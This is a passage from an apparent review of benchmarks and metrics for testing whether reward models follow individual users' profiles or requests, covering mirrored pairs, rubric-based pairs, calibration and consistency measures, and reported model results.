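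Zhou and Li required any two of the four styles to be at least 8 steps apart in total, out of a possible 20. Suppose one response is highly formal, terse, technical, objective and well structured, while another is casual, verbose, in layman's language, balanced and loosely structured. If they differ by 4 steps in formality, 4 in conciseness, 3 in technicality, 1 in objectivity and 2 in structure, the total is 14 and the pair qualifies.

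Next, an LLM read all four responses together and wrote a new request for each, meant to make that response the only fully suitable one. In an item on defining "armed robbery", a terse, highly formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. Finally, LLMs wrote two paraphrases of each request, to test whether a reward model keeps its ranking when the same preference is phrased differently. Each item therefore has 4 responses and 12 requests, for totals of 4,388 and 13,164.

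This extends the mirrored pair from two responses to four, each correct for one of four preferences and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignores the request and always ranks the responses in the same order picks the correct one 25% of the time, because the response it ranks first is correct for only one of the four preferences. If the test compares the correct response with each of the others, the correct response wins three comparisons when the model ranks it first, two when second, one when third and none when last. Across the four preferences, that is 6 wins in 12 comparisons, or 50%, so a fixed ranking scores no better than chance on either measure.

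A weakness of this design is that the LLM had already seen the responses when it wrote the requests, so it could describe a feature that set one response apart, whether or not any user would ask for it. The responses were written for the neutral prompt, without a workshop or teenagers in mind, so the "correct" one may be a mediocre answer to the new request that is only better than the other three. The requests also blur the line between a preference and an instruction. Someone who asks for a precise legal definition has said what the answer should be like, whereas the reward model has to infer this from Karl's profile.

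Quality control relied mainly on other models. Two LLMs reviewed the requests and responses, and GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements. Programs checked mathematical answers and ran the code, so that a wrong solution couldn't make one response better for everyone. Zhou and Li also inspected a random 20% of the items by hand. The LLM reviewers judged qualities such as whether the styles were distinct, rather than choosing between the responses, as the test requires. An item could therefore pass review even if a reasonable person might choose either response. One of the reviewers, DeepSeek-V3.2, was also among the reward models tested.

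All five of the benchmark's dimensions concern language, so it covers style in much more detail than Ghate and colleagues' four families do, but it doesn't cover values. Zhou and Li note that it also omits cultural context and the user's background, and is only in English.

### Meeting or missing a rubric

Karl's survey answers describe his general outlook, but when he asks a particular question, he may also want something specific from the answer that no survey would reveal. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the response pairs in *Personalized RewardBench* around such needs. They started from LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions from real users on arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Each question comes with a rubric listing the points that a good answer for that user should cover, with an average of about five points per test question. The user's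 profile contains up to ten of their past questions, selected for relevance to the current one, along with the background they gave.

Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote both responses to each question. For the chosen response, it received the rubric and had to satisfy it. For the rejected one, it had to avoid the rubric's points while still answering the question. This produced 2,830 pairs, one for each user.

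Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and rated every response from 1 to 5. If they found a response unsatisfactory, they explained why, and the model rewrote it using their comments. The first round of rewriting affected 156 pairs and the second 26. These are the average ratings, with the chosen response first and the rejected one second:

| Subject | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Fit with the rubric |
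|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.84 / 1.46 |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.88 / 1.44 |
| Society and culture | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the responses are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user. The ratings come close to supporting this, since the chosen and rejected responses differ by about 3.4 points in fit with the rubric and by far less on general qualities. But the rejected responses score lower on every general quality in every subject, and the gap in helpfulness reaches 0.67 for society and culture. Annotators may have marked down a response's helpfulness because it missed everything the user wanted. That explanation works less well for factuality, which shouldn't depend on what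 the user wants.

The rejected response in each pair fails to meet one user's wishes, but it doesn't satisfy anyone else's, so no other user in the benchmark would prefer it. Each pair therefore has one fixed answer, and a reward model that can detect the slightly better response has an advantage even if it knows nothing about the user. A small difference in quality would matter less if the pairs were mirrored, with each response preferred by a different user.

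The results suggest that models do have such an advantage. Ma and colleagues leave the profile out of the main test because most reward models aren't trained to use one, and the best model still reaches about 76%. They attribute this to overlap between personal and general standards. In one example, a user's rubric includes communication with a supervisor. The chosen response encourages a structured conversation, which is good advice for almost anyone, while the rejected one focuses on technical matters.

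Ma and colleagues also tested whether writing style alone revealed the chosen response. One simple classifier used only the frequencies of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of". Another used only measures such as length, punctuation and average sentence length. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy, which they take as evidence that style alone can't reliably identify the chosen response. Yet 65% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so style does help somewhat in predicting which response was chosen.

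In another, more reassuring check, an LLM rephrased every response, and the accuracy of six classifier reward models changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points. The models apparently didn't rely much on particular phrases. But rephrasing would preserve any difference in general usefulness, so this check can't rule out that explanation.

Ma and colleagues also ran an oracle test, in which Gemini-3-Flash was given the correct rubric and chose correctly between 97.8% and 99.1% of the time, depending on the subject. They infer that the pairs are clear and that the lower scores of reward models aren't due to noise. That seems right, but the evidence is limited because Gemini-3-Flash also wrote both responses, using the same rubric. The test shows that the model can recognise a difference it was told to create. The annotators' ratings are better evidence that the difference is real, because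 they came from people.

Mirroring these pairs would require a second user with a similar question but a different rubric, so that each user's chosen response could serve as the other's rejected one. Such users would be hard to find among real questions, and some rubrics would overlap too much to be useful. The remaining pairs would keep this benchmark's main strength, which is that its preferences come from what people actually wanted to know.

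### What machine-written pairs can establish

Language models wrote the responses in all three benchmarks. Zhou and Li used seven LLMs to increase variety, but they acknowledge that the texts may still share patterns typical of LLMs and be less diverse than human writing. They leave open whether reward models would rank differently on human-written responses.

Generated text also tends to exaggerate the differences it is meant to show. Ghate and colleagues' harder versions have an average reading level of grade 21.9 on a scale based on years of schooling, far beyond an ordinary university degree. Few chatbots would offer users a choice between text that difficult and plain English. Pitis and colleagues made a similar compromise. They generated their data using GPT-4 Turbo and a complex series of prompts so that people would be likely to agree with the labels, but this made the correct response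 rather easy to identify from the context.

Ghate and colleagues defend this kind of simplification. A controlled test removes complications that would make the task harder in practice, so they treat its result as an upper bound on steerability. On this view, a reward model that can't follow Karl's profile when the two responses differ sharply probably can't when they differ subtly. A high score would be much weaker evidence of steerability in practice, since the model might depend on the exaggerated differences.

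The argument is convincing for the responses but less so for the whole task, because some features of the benchmark make it harder than ordinary use. A company might give a reward model the ten most relevant facts about Karl instead of 200 survey answers, and Karl's own messages would often contain further clues. One pair in six is also designed so that the user's values conflict with his style preference, which may happen less often among real responses. A system could therefore do better in practice than in the test. The score is an upper bound only if these differences make the test harder by less than the simplified responses make it easier.

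A more basic objection is that the users never chose between the responses themselves. The survey respondent who said that God was unimportant never saw the two answers to "Should I believe in God?" He might have preferred the religious one because he already knew the secular arguments and wanted to hear the others. Ghate and colleagues concede that people's preferences depend on context and don't always match their stated values. Their benchmark still marks as correct the response that someone with those values should prefer, on a straightforward reading of the values. A reward model that predicted people's actual choices more accurately would lose points wherever those choices differed from the benchmark's answers.

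Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving people the same survey questions and then asking them to choose between the responses. This would show how often people choose the response their survey answers predict. The study would be fairly small because there are only 576 different pairs.

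## How steerability is scored, and how it differs from accuracy on fixed data

The standard test of a reward model uses fixed preference data and involves no user. It measures pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the correct response higher.

### One correct answer for everybody

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, gave this test its usual form. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two responses separately and wins the item if

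r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected)

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Many of the pairs differ in a way anyone can check, such as working code versus code with a bug. Lambert and colleagues state that a good reward model should get such pairs right every time.

They had good reason to avoid disputed pairs, which make good models hard to tell apart. Earlier test sets came from records of annotators' choices, and annotators disagreed so often that no model could be expected to exceed about 60–70% accuracy. But removing the disputed pairs also removes every item on which a user's values could matter.

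Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts are new ones from real users, and in most domains the model has to pick one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Three of the six domains come close to the question of differing users:

- For safety, Malik and colleagues kept the items conservative wherever users might disagree about what a model should do.
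- The "Ties" domain has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. This tests whether a model is suitably indifferent between red and green, but Ruth and Karl aren't indifferent between their two responses.
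- For precise instruction following, the prompt includes a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", which only one response obeys. A model has to read the constraint to choose reliably, which makes this the nearest thing to steering. It is also hard. The model with the best overall score got 98.4% on recognising on-topic answers and 66.3% here. Still, no item reverses the constraint, so the correct response never becomes the wrong one.

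### Why ignoring the user gives exactly 50%

Take a mirrored pair in which A is correct under profile s and B is correct under profile s′. Let d(s) be the difference between the two scores:

d(s) = r(x, A, s) − r(x, B, s)

The model is right under s if d(s) > 0, and right under s′ if d(s′) < 0. If it ignores the profile, d(s) = d(s′), so exactly one of the two judgements is right unless both values are zero. Without such ties, the model gets M of its 2M judgements right over M mirrored pairs, which is 50%.

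The derivation does not depend on how good the model is. A reward model that ignores the profile gets 50% even if it has a perfect score on RewardBench, and so does one that always prefers the longer response or one that reads the profile but changes both scores equally. Conversely, a model could follow every profile correctly and still fail to notice a bug in a program. Accuracy on fixed data therefore logically implies nothing about steerability, though the two could still be correlated in practice if more capable models happened to be better at both.

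Some LLM judges favour whichever response comes first in the prompt. If Ruth prefers A, Karl prefers B, and each profile is shown with the preferred response first, a judge that always picks the first response gets both right without using either profile. Testers can prevent this by keeping the order the same within a mirrored pair, or by running both orders and averaging the scores.

### What a reward model learns when annotators disagree

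Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied how a reward model handles disagreement in its training data when it receives no information about users. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input, including who the annotator is. They proved that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure taken from a voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

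The Borda count of a response a is its average success against all n responses:

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum of p(a, b) over every response b

Here p(a, b) is the share of annotators who choose a over b, and a response compared with itself counts as 0.5. The majority's favourite wins when there are two responses, but may not when there are three or more.

The family question could also have a response C, which advises the reader to put friends and work ahead of relatives. Of 100 annotators, 60 might rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40 B, C, A.

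| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The reward model ranks B first because B beats C every time, even though 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B. If those 60 falsely said they preferred C to B, B's count would fall to 0.43 and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators generally have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

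Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns in training to mention it less. If the information is worth 10 to each low-income student and −1 to each of the others, and 20% of students have low incomes, mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

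If the specification includes the student's income, the context is no longer hidden, and the model can choose a different winner for each group. Without the income, even a model that has learned the Borda ranking perfectly scores 50% on mirrored pairs.

### Separate dimensions, same labels for everyone

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single verdict with separate results on six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its benchmark, MRMBench, uses the vector that a reward model computes just before its score, rather than the score itself. With the reward model kept fixed, a small classifier is trained to predict a label from that vector, such as whether the response is succinct or verbose. If the classifier succeeds, the vector contains information about that label. The benchmark has an easy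 version with two labels per dimension and a hard version with three.

The chance level here isn't 50%, because some labels are more common than others. Five of the 16 models in the main results score exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version. Such different models are unlikely to get the same score by coincidence, so these classifiers probably gave the more common label every time.

MRMBench doesn't test steering, since it gives a verbose response the same label whether Ruth or Karl is reading it, but it could help explain why steering fails. If a reward model keeps choosing long responses for Karl, who wants short ones, a probe can show whether the model's internal vector distinguishes long responses from short ones. If it does, the problem is how the model uses his profile.

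### Accuracy, the baseline and the oracle setting

The simplest score that does involve the user is accuracy given the profile:

Acc(s) = the share of judgements in which r(x, y⁺, s) > r(x, y⁻, s)

where y⁺ is the response that is correct under s and y⁻ is the other one. Chance is 50%.

On data that isn't mirrored, this figure can be high for the wrong reason, so testers subtract the no-context baseline:

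Gain = Acc(profile) − Acc(no profile)

A model that ignores the profile has a gain of 0. On the pairs built from users' rubrics, the best model reached about 76% accuracy without a profile. If it reached 80% with one, its gain would be only about 4 points despite the respectable accuracy.

The baseline is also a check on the data, because with perfectly mirrored pairs it has to be 50%, apart from ties and unusable answers. Ghate and colleagues expected chance performance without a profile, but report that their best model scored 42% without one and about 75% with one. About 8 points of that 33-point gain only brought the model up to chance, so it isn't equivalent to a 33-point gain from a 50% baseline.

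The distance from the oracle setting compares two ways of supplying the same facts:

Gap = Acc(relevant facts only) − Acc(full profile)

Ghate and colleagues found a gap of about 25 points. A large gap suggests that the model has trouble finding the relevant facts, but a small one is ambiguous. A perfect model has a gap of 0, and so does a model that ignores the user's information and scores 50% in both settings. Combining all three scores helps. For example, a model that scores 50% without a profile, 75% with the full profile and 99% in the oracle setting has gained 25 of the 49 points that the relevant facts allow.

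### Two models with the same accuracy

Accuracy counts each judgement separately, so it discards the link between the two halves of a mirrored pair. Testers can recover it by counting the pairs in which both judgements are right:

Both right = the share of mirrored pairs with d(s) > 0 and d(s′) < 0

A model that guesses each time gets both right on 25% of pairs. One that ignores the profile never does.

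Consider two invented reward models, P and Q, which both have an accuracy of 75%.

| Model | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the profile | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| P | 50% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Q | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% |

Accuracy is the "both right" share plus half the "one right" share, which gives 75% for both P (50 + 25) and Q (60 + 15). Both therefore gain 25 points over the 50% baseline.

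When exactly one judgement is right, the model has ranked the same response first for both users. When both are wrong, it has changed its ranking in the wrong direction, putting B first for Ruth and A first for Karl. P changes its ranking on half the pairs and is right every time it does. Q changes its ranking on 70% of the pairs and is right on 86% of those (60 out of every 70).

Q has a higher "both right" share than P, but it may not steer better. A model that applies the profile correctly on half of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest would get both right on 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of pairs, one right on 25% and both wrong on 12.5%, which is close to Q. A model that applies the profile correctly on half of the pairs and follows a fixed preference on the rest would match P exactly. The two models may well be equally good at applying the profile and differ only in what they do on the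 remaining pairs. Q's "both wrong" share is evidence that it gets some pairs fully right by chance. A "both right" figure is therefore hard to interpret without the "both wrong" figure.

The difference between P and Q still matters to users. If P's fixed preference always matches Ruth's values, she gets the right response 100% of the time and Karl only 50%. Q could also serve them unequally, but the largest gap would be 90% for Ruth and 60% for Karl. Overall accuracy is 75% in both cases and doesn't show these gaps, so testers should also report accuracy separately for users with opposite values.

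### More candidates and reworded requests

In best-of-N selection, beating one rival isn't enough. Zhou and Li therefore report best-of-N accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the right response beats all the others:

BoN accuracy = the share of items in which r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y) for every other response y

Here the request x does the work of the profile. With four candidates, chance is 25%.

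Best-of-N accuracy is usually much lower than pairwise accuracy. The best classifier tested won 70% of its pairwise comparisons but ranked the right response first only 49% of the time. If its errors had been independent, the right response would have won all three of its comparisons only 34% of the time (0.7³). The errors evidently cluster, with the model getting some requests completely right and making several mistakes on others.

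Zhou and Li use the three phrasings of each preference to measure ranking consistency:

Consistency = the share of cases in which the three rankings are the same

Four responses have 24 possible orders, so random rankings would agree across all three phrasings only (1/24)² of the time, or about 0.2%. A model that ignores the request scores 100%, so consistency is informative about steering only alongside accuracy. One large LLM judge almost matched the best classifier's pairwise accuracy, but gave the same ranking for all three phrasings only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the classifier. Such a judge might serve Karl well or badly depending on how he words his request.

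The measure is stricter than best-of-N selection requires. A model fails if it swaps the third and fourth responses, even though the user would see the same answer. Counting how often the top response stays the same would better reflect what the user sees.

Consistency could also help tell P from Q. If Q is guessing on half of its pairs, rewording the profile should change many of those choices, but it should not change P's, because P's preference is fixed.

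### Direction and proportion

All the scores so far assume that the specification points clearly one way. They measure what Hong and colleagues call directional steerability, which is whether a model's ranking moves towards a preference when the model is given examples of it. In one test, they supply examples from safety and helpfulness datasets, with either the original labels or every label reversed, and check whether the model follows the examples on new pairs. A reward model that ignores the examples and agrees with 80% of the original labels gets 20% of the reversed ones right, so it averages 50%, consistent with the derivation.

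Real users are less tidy. Karl may have chosen the shorter response in seven cases out of ten and the longer one in the other three. To measure calibrated steerability on mixtures like this, Hong and colleagues reverse a fraction f of the examples, with f running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and record p(f), the share of new pairs on which the model follows the reversed preference. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the two:

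ECE = the average of |p(f) − f| over the 11 values of f

If 30% of the examples are reversed, the model should follow the reversed preference on 30% of the new pairs. Hong and colleagues also report the root-mean-square error, which gives large distances more weight by squaring each distance before averaging.

ECE has no single chance level. Some simple patterns of behaviour show what its values mean:

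| Behaviour | ECE |
|---|---|
| Follows the examples in exact proportion | 0 |
| Always follows the majority of the examples | 0.18 |
| Guesses | 0.27 |
| Always follows the original labels | 0.50 |

In the second row, the model is assumed to choose each side half the time when the examples are split evenly. The reward model that Hong and colleagues trained to learn from examples had an ECE of 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64, both better than following the majority.

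This may not be the right target. Suppose 30% of the examples are reversed, and a reward model responds by giving the original preference a probability of 70% on every new pair. That seems ideal given the evidence, but the originally preferred response scores higher in every pair, so p(0.3) is 0 and the model is 0.3 away from the target. To score perfectly, the model would have to rank the other response higher in 30% of the pairs, even if nothing distinguished those pairs from the rest. Averaging the model's predicted probabilities instead of counting its choices would avoid this problem.

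The best behaviour also depends on how a developer uses the scores. If Karl likes short answers 70% of the time and nothing indicates when, always showing him the short answer satisfies him 70% of the time, while randomly showing it 70% of the time satisfies him 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Following the majority is therefore better for best-of-N selection. Matching the proportions matters more when the size of the score affects the result, as in reinforcement learning, or when the mixture represents a population whose minority should also get some of the answers it prefers.

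### Overshoot and side effects

A model can also move in the right direction but too far, or change something nobody asked it to change. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure these errors separately in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They test text-rewriting language models, not reward models, but the geometry is useful for both.

They describe each text as a point whose coordinates, from 0 to 1, are attributes such as reading difficulty and length. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the text the user wants and ẑ the text the model writes. The steering error is the distance from ẑ to z*, which they split into two parts:

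miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ distance from z₀ to z*

orthogonality = error at right angles to that direction ÷ distance from z₀ to ẑ

Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a length of 0.3, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in length. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.9 and a length of 0.6. It overshot the requested 0.4 change in difficulty by 0.2, so miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. As a side effect, it also increased the length by 0.3. The total movement was √(0.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.67, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.67 ≈ 0.45. The ideal score on both measures is 0.

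Chang and colleagues tested this on 2,048 combinations of texts and goals, using fixed rules to measure difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455. Some of the remaining miscalibration was unavoidable because the requests used vague words such as "slightly" and "much". Side effects were harder to reduce. Even the best model had a median orthogonality of 0.718, and rewording the prompts didn't solve the problem, even when they told the model not to change anything else. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

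Reward models can make both kinds of error. A model overshoots if it learns that Karl likes short answers and then ranks a useless two-word reply above a helpful paragraph. To look for side effects, a tester could change one line of Karl's profile and count the rankings that change when they shouldn't. The pairs that Ghate and colleagues built would suit this test well. For example, if Karl's preference changes from short answers to long ones, the ranking of two long responses with opposite values should stay the same. A model that ignores profiles would have no side effects, so this count, like consistency, should be reported with accuracy.

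Fixed preference data is also useful for checking whether steering makes a reward model less accurate when the right answer is the same for every user. Karl's views on family have no bearing on whether a program works, so the model should choose the correct code with or without his profile. If adding the profile lowered its accuracy on such pairs from 95% to 85%, steering would be causing mistakes that hurt every user.

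## How well reward models follow a stated profile

In October 2025, Ghate and colleagues reported that the best of six reward models chose the right response about 75% of the time when it had a user's full profile, compared with over 99% in the oracle setting. Most of the gap is probably because the model has to find the relevant lines among about 200 others.

### Six models and 200 statements

Four of the models were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. The other two were classifiers from the Skywork series, each with 8 billion parameters. All six date from 2024 or 2025.

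The judges were tested under eleven conditions. One gave no information about the user, one gave only the user's values, and one gave only style preferences. Three gave both, with an instruction to put values first, an instruction to put style first, or no instruction about priority. The other five repeated the conditions that included user information and added a request for step-by-step reasoning. Classifiers can't write out their reasoning, so they were tested only under the first six.

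The table gives the accuracy of five of the models. In the last two columns, the prompt contained the full profile and put values first.

| Model | Style preferences only | Full profile | Full profile, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 60.6% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.5% | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.6% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 59.6% | 54.5% |
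| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (classifier) | 58.0% | 56.2% | – |

The headline result's "about 75%" presumably comes from the 73.5% for GPT-4.1-Mini. These figures are for pairs that vary in length, reading difficulty or confidence. Accuracy was generally about 3 points lower for pairs that varied in warmth. Ghate and colleagues list length, reading difficulty and confidence separately, but the three sets of averages are almost identical to the second decimal place. Different texts would be unlikely to produce such similar averages, so the three rows probably repeat one pooled figure. They can't show whether models follow a preference about length more easily than one about confidence.

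A score of 62.5% from style preferences alone is better than it looks, because a model that followed those preferences perfectly but had no information about the user's values would average only 67%. Of the six pairs in each set, two differ only in style, two only in values, and two in both. Such a model would get both style pairs right, along with the mixed pair in which style and values favour the same response. It would get the other mixed pair wrong, since the response that matches the user's values counts as correct. Guessing on the two value pairs would add one correct answer on average, for a total of 4 out of 6. Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Mini all come fairly close to 67%.

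The models made much less of the value statements. A model that follows the values perfectly but knows nothing about style gets four pairs right and guesses on the other two, for 5 out of 6, or 83%. With values alone and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1-Mini scored 67.4%, Gemini-2.5-Flash 62.9%, Qwen-2.5-7B 57.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 53.0%. The two style pairs should contribute 50%, because half of the simulated users prefer each style. That makes it possible to work out accuracy on the four pairs that values decide. For GPT-4.1-Mini, it is

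(6 × 67.4 − 2 × 50) / 4 ≈ 76%

The same calculation gives about 69% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 61% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. So given a profile in which friends and work matter more to Karl than family, the smallest judges pick the response that fits it only slightly more often than chance.

Ghate and colleagues conclude that values help LLM judges more than style preferences do, while classifiers do better with style. With reasoning, the two larger judges did score higher with values, but both small ones scored higher with style preferences. That is a poor result for the small judges, because values decide four of the six pairs and should help more if a model can use them.

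The value statements do not seem to have helped the classifier. Its accuracy was 58.0% with four sentences about style, and it fell to 57.1% when the prompt also included the value statements with no instruction about priority. When the prompt said to put values first, accuracy was 56.2%. A possible reason is that little in a classifier's usual training resembles 200 lines about parliament, neighbours and religion.

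### Why the baseline lies below 50%

Without a profile, the best model scored 42% instead of the expected 50%, and Ghate and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The whole shortfall must come from the four pairs that values decide, because the users' style preferences are evenly split. That split puts accuracy on the two style-only pairs at 50%, so accuracy on the other four is (6 × 42 − 2 × 50) / 4 = 38%.

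On those pairs, the score of a model with a fixed preference depends on how the 18 survey respondents answered. If 11 of them said that God was important, a model that always favoured the secular response would be right only 39% of the time. All six models lean towards secular responses by default, so the most likely explanation is that the selected respondents disagreed with that leaning more often than they agreed.

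Another possibility is that the judges sometimes gave unusable answers, which would count as errors. That can't be the full explanation, because a classifier always returns a score, and the overall average for one classifier, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, implies that it averaged about 48% across the no-profile and values-only conditions. Unless the value statements lowered its accuracy, it must also have scored below 50% with no profile.

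If this is right, the value statements changed the best model's choices more than overall accuracy suggests. On the pairs that values decide, its accuracy rose from 38% without a profile to 76% with the values and reasoning, so the profile often changed its default choice. The default may still have had an effect, since accuracy was 1–2 points higher for users in the two secular quadrants of the survey map.

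### Where step-by-step reasoning helped

The reasoning prompt required the judge to identify the parts of the profile relevant to the question, compare each response with them, and then choose a response.

The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, suggest that the search was what mattered:

| Model | Style only | Full profile, no priority | Full profile, values first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | −0.1 | +4.4 | +6.2 |
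| Qwen-2.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.9 | −5.1 |

Reasoning helped GPT-4.1-Mini and Qwen-2.5-7B when the prompt contained 200 value statements, but not when it contained only four sentences about style, which need no searching. In an example from Ghate and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Mini judged responses to the question about belief in God for a secular user. Without reasoning, it picked the response that affirmed faith. With reasoning, it cited the user's statement that "God is not important in my life", along with the user's support for traditional norms for children, and picked the response that acknowledged secular alternatives.

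The result for Gemini-2.5-Flash is weak evidence about reasoning in general, because Ghate and colleagues switched off the model's built-in thinking and capped its output at 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They suspect that these limits reduced its performance.

They describe Llama-3.1-8B as not improving, but it lost 5 or 6 points. When the prompt put style first, its accuracy fell by 9 points. They suggest that a model has to recognise the relevant values before reasoning can help. If a small model picks out the wrong lines in the first step, the later steps make it rely on them.

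Newer judges can probably do better than these figures. GPT-4.1-Mini is a small model, and many later models reason at length before answering, even without a special prompt. Better models also seem likely to improve quickly on this task, because the profile usually contains the relevant statement in plain words. The classifier's problem seems harder to fix this way, since the classifier can't write out an intermediate step.

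### When the preference is in the request

Zhou and Li (results from May 2026) put the preference in the request itself, so almost no searching is needed. They tested 24 combinations of a model and a method of getting scores from it, using models of 7 to 685 billion parameters.

The scoring method makes a large difference for LLM judges. In one method, the judge ranks all four responses together. In another, it scores each response separately from 1 to 10. In a third, the judge is asked whether a response is good, and the probability of "yes" is used as the score.

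| Model and scoring method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, classifier | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "yes" | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
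| DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Any model that ignores the request | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The Skywork classifier has the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, and Qwen3-235B has the highest best-of-N accuracy, 49.27%. The classifier's best-of-N accuracy is 49.16%, a difference of about 15 of the 13,164 requests, so the two are effectively tied on that measure. A pairwise accuracy of 70% is not very high for a test in which the user says what they want, because a reward model could reach it by following the request in 40% of comparisons and using a fixed ranking in the rest.

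How classifiers compare with judges depends on where the preference is stated. The larger judges beat the Skywork classifier by more than 10 points when the preference is in a long profile, but an 8-billion-parameter classifier matches a 235-billion-parameter judge when it is in the request. An older classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, appears to have been used in both tests, and it scored 64.7% with the preference in the request and 56–59% with it in a full profile. Classifiers learn to score responses to requests, and a request for a short answer makes a short answer better in the ordinary sense. The tests also differ in that one covers only style and the other covers values too. Even so, the results suggest that classifiers can follow preferences stated in a familiar form better than their failure with profiles implies.

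Not every classifier adapted to the request. RM-Mistral-7B had a pairwise accuracy of 50.0% and a best-of-N accuracy of 25.2%, almost exactly what a model would get by always ranking the four responses in the same order.

Two versions of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B with the same underlying model allow a comparison between an explicit reward model and the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model. The explicit reward model, a classifier, scored 62.7% pairwise and 39.3% best-of-N, and its rankings were more consistent. The DPO version scored 55.4% and 31.1%, and its implicit reward followed the user's request only a little better than chance.

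### How scoring methods affect the comparison

Some of the weakest results for judges partly reflect the scoring rules. Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each response from 1 to 10, had a pairwise accuracy of 30.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou and Li count a comparison as correct only if the right response scores strictly higher, and a judge that uses whole numbers will often give two decent responses the same score. A judge that ignored the request and tied on 40% of comparisons would get half of the other 60% right, for an accuracy of 30%. Responses also received a default score of 5 when a judge failed three times to return a valid score, which would produce more ties. Classifiers almost never tie because their scores have many decimal places. Counting each tie as half a correct answer would compare judges and classifiers more fairly.

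Judges that rank all four responses at once have low consistency, which ties can't explain. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same ranking for all three phrasings only 1.6% of the time, and the largest models did so 10–16% of the time. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders in one step, which makes the rankings more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

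The order of the responses may also cause some of the instability. Zhou and Li shuffled the responses before showing them to the judge, to reduce the effect of position. If they shuffled them separately for each phrasing, a judge that favoured the first response could change its ranking even if the new wording had no effect on it. A classifier scores each response separately, so the order can't affect it. Keeping the same order for all three phrasings would show how much of the instability comes from wording. The distinction matters less to someone choosing a reward model, because Karl would get different answers to the same request either way, unless the developer averaged over several orders.

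Making the judge larger improved accuracy modestly. Qwen3-235B scored 3.0 points higher in pairwise accuracy and 5.5 points higher in best-of-N accuracy than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that used the probability of "yes". The small judge was competitive because that scoring method suited it. When both models instead ranked all four responses, Qwen3-235B led by 11.5 points in pairwise accuracy.

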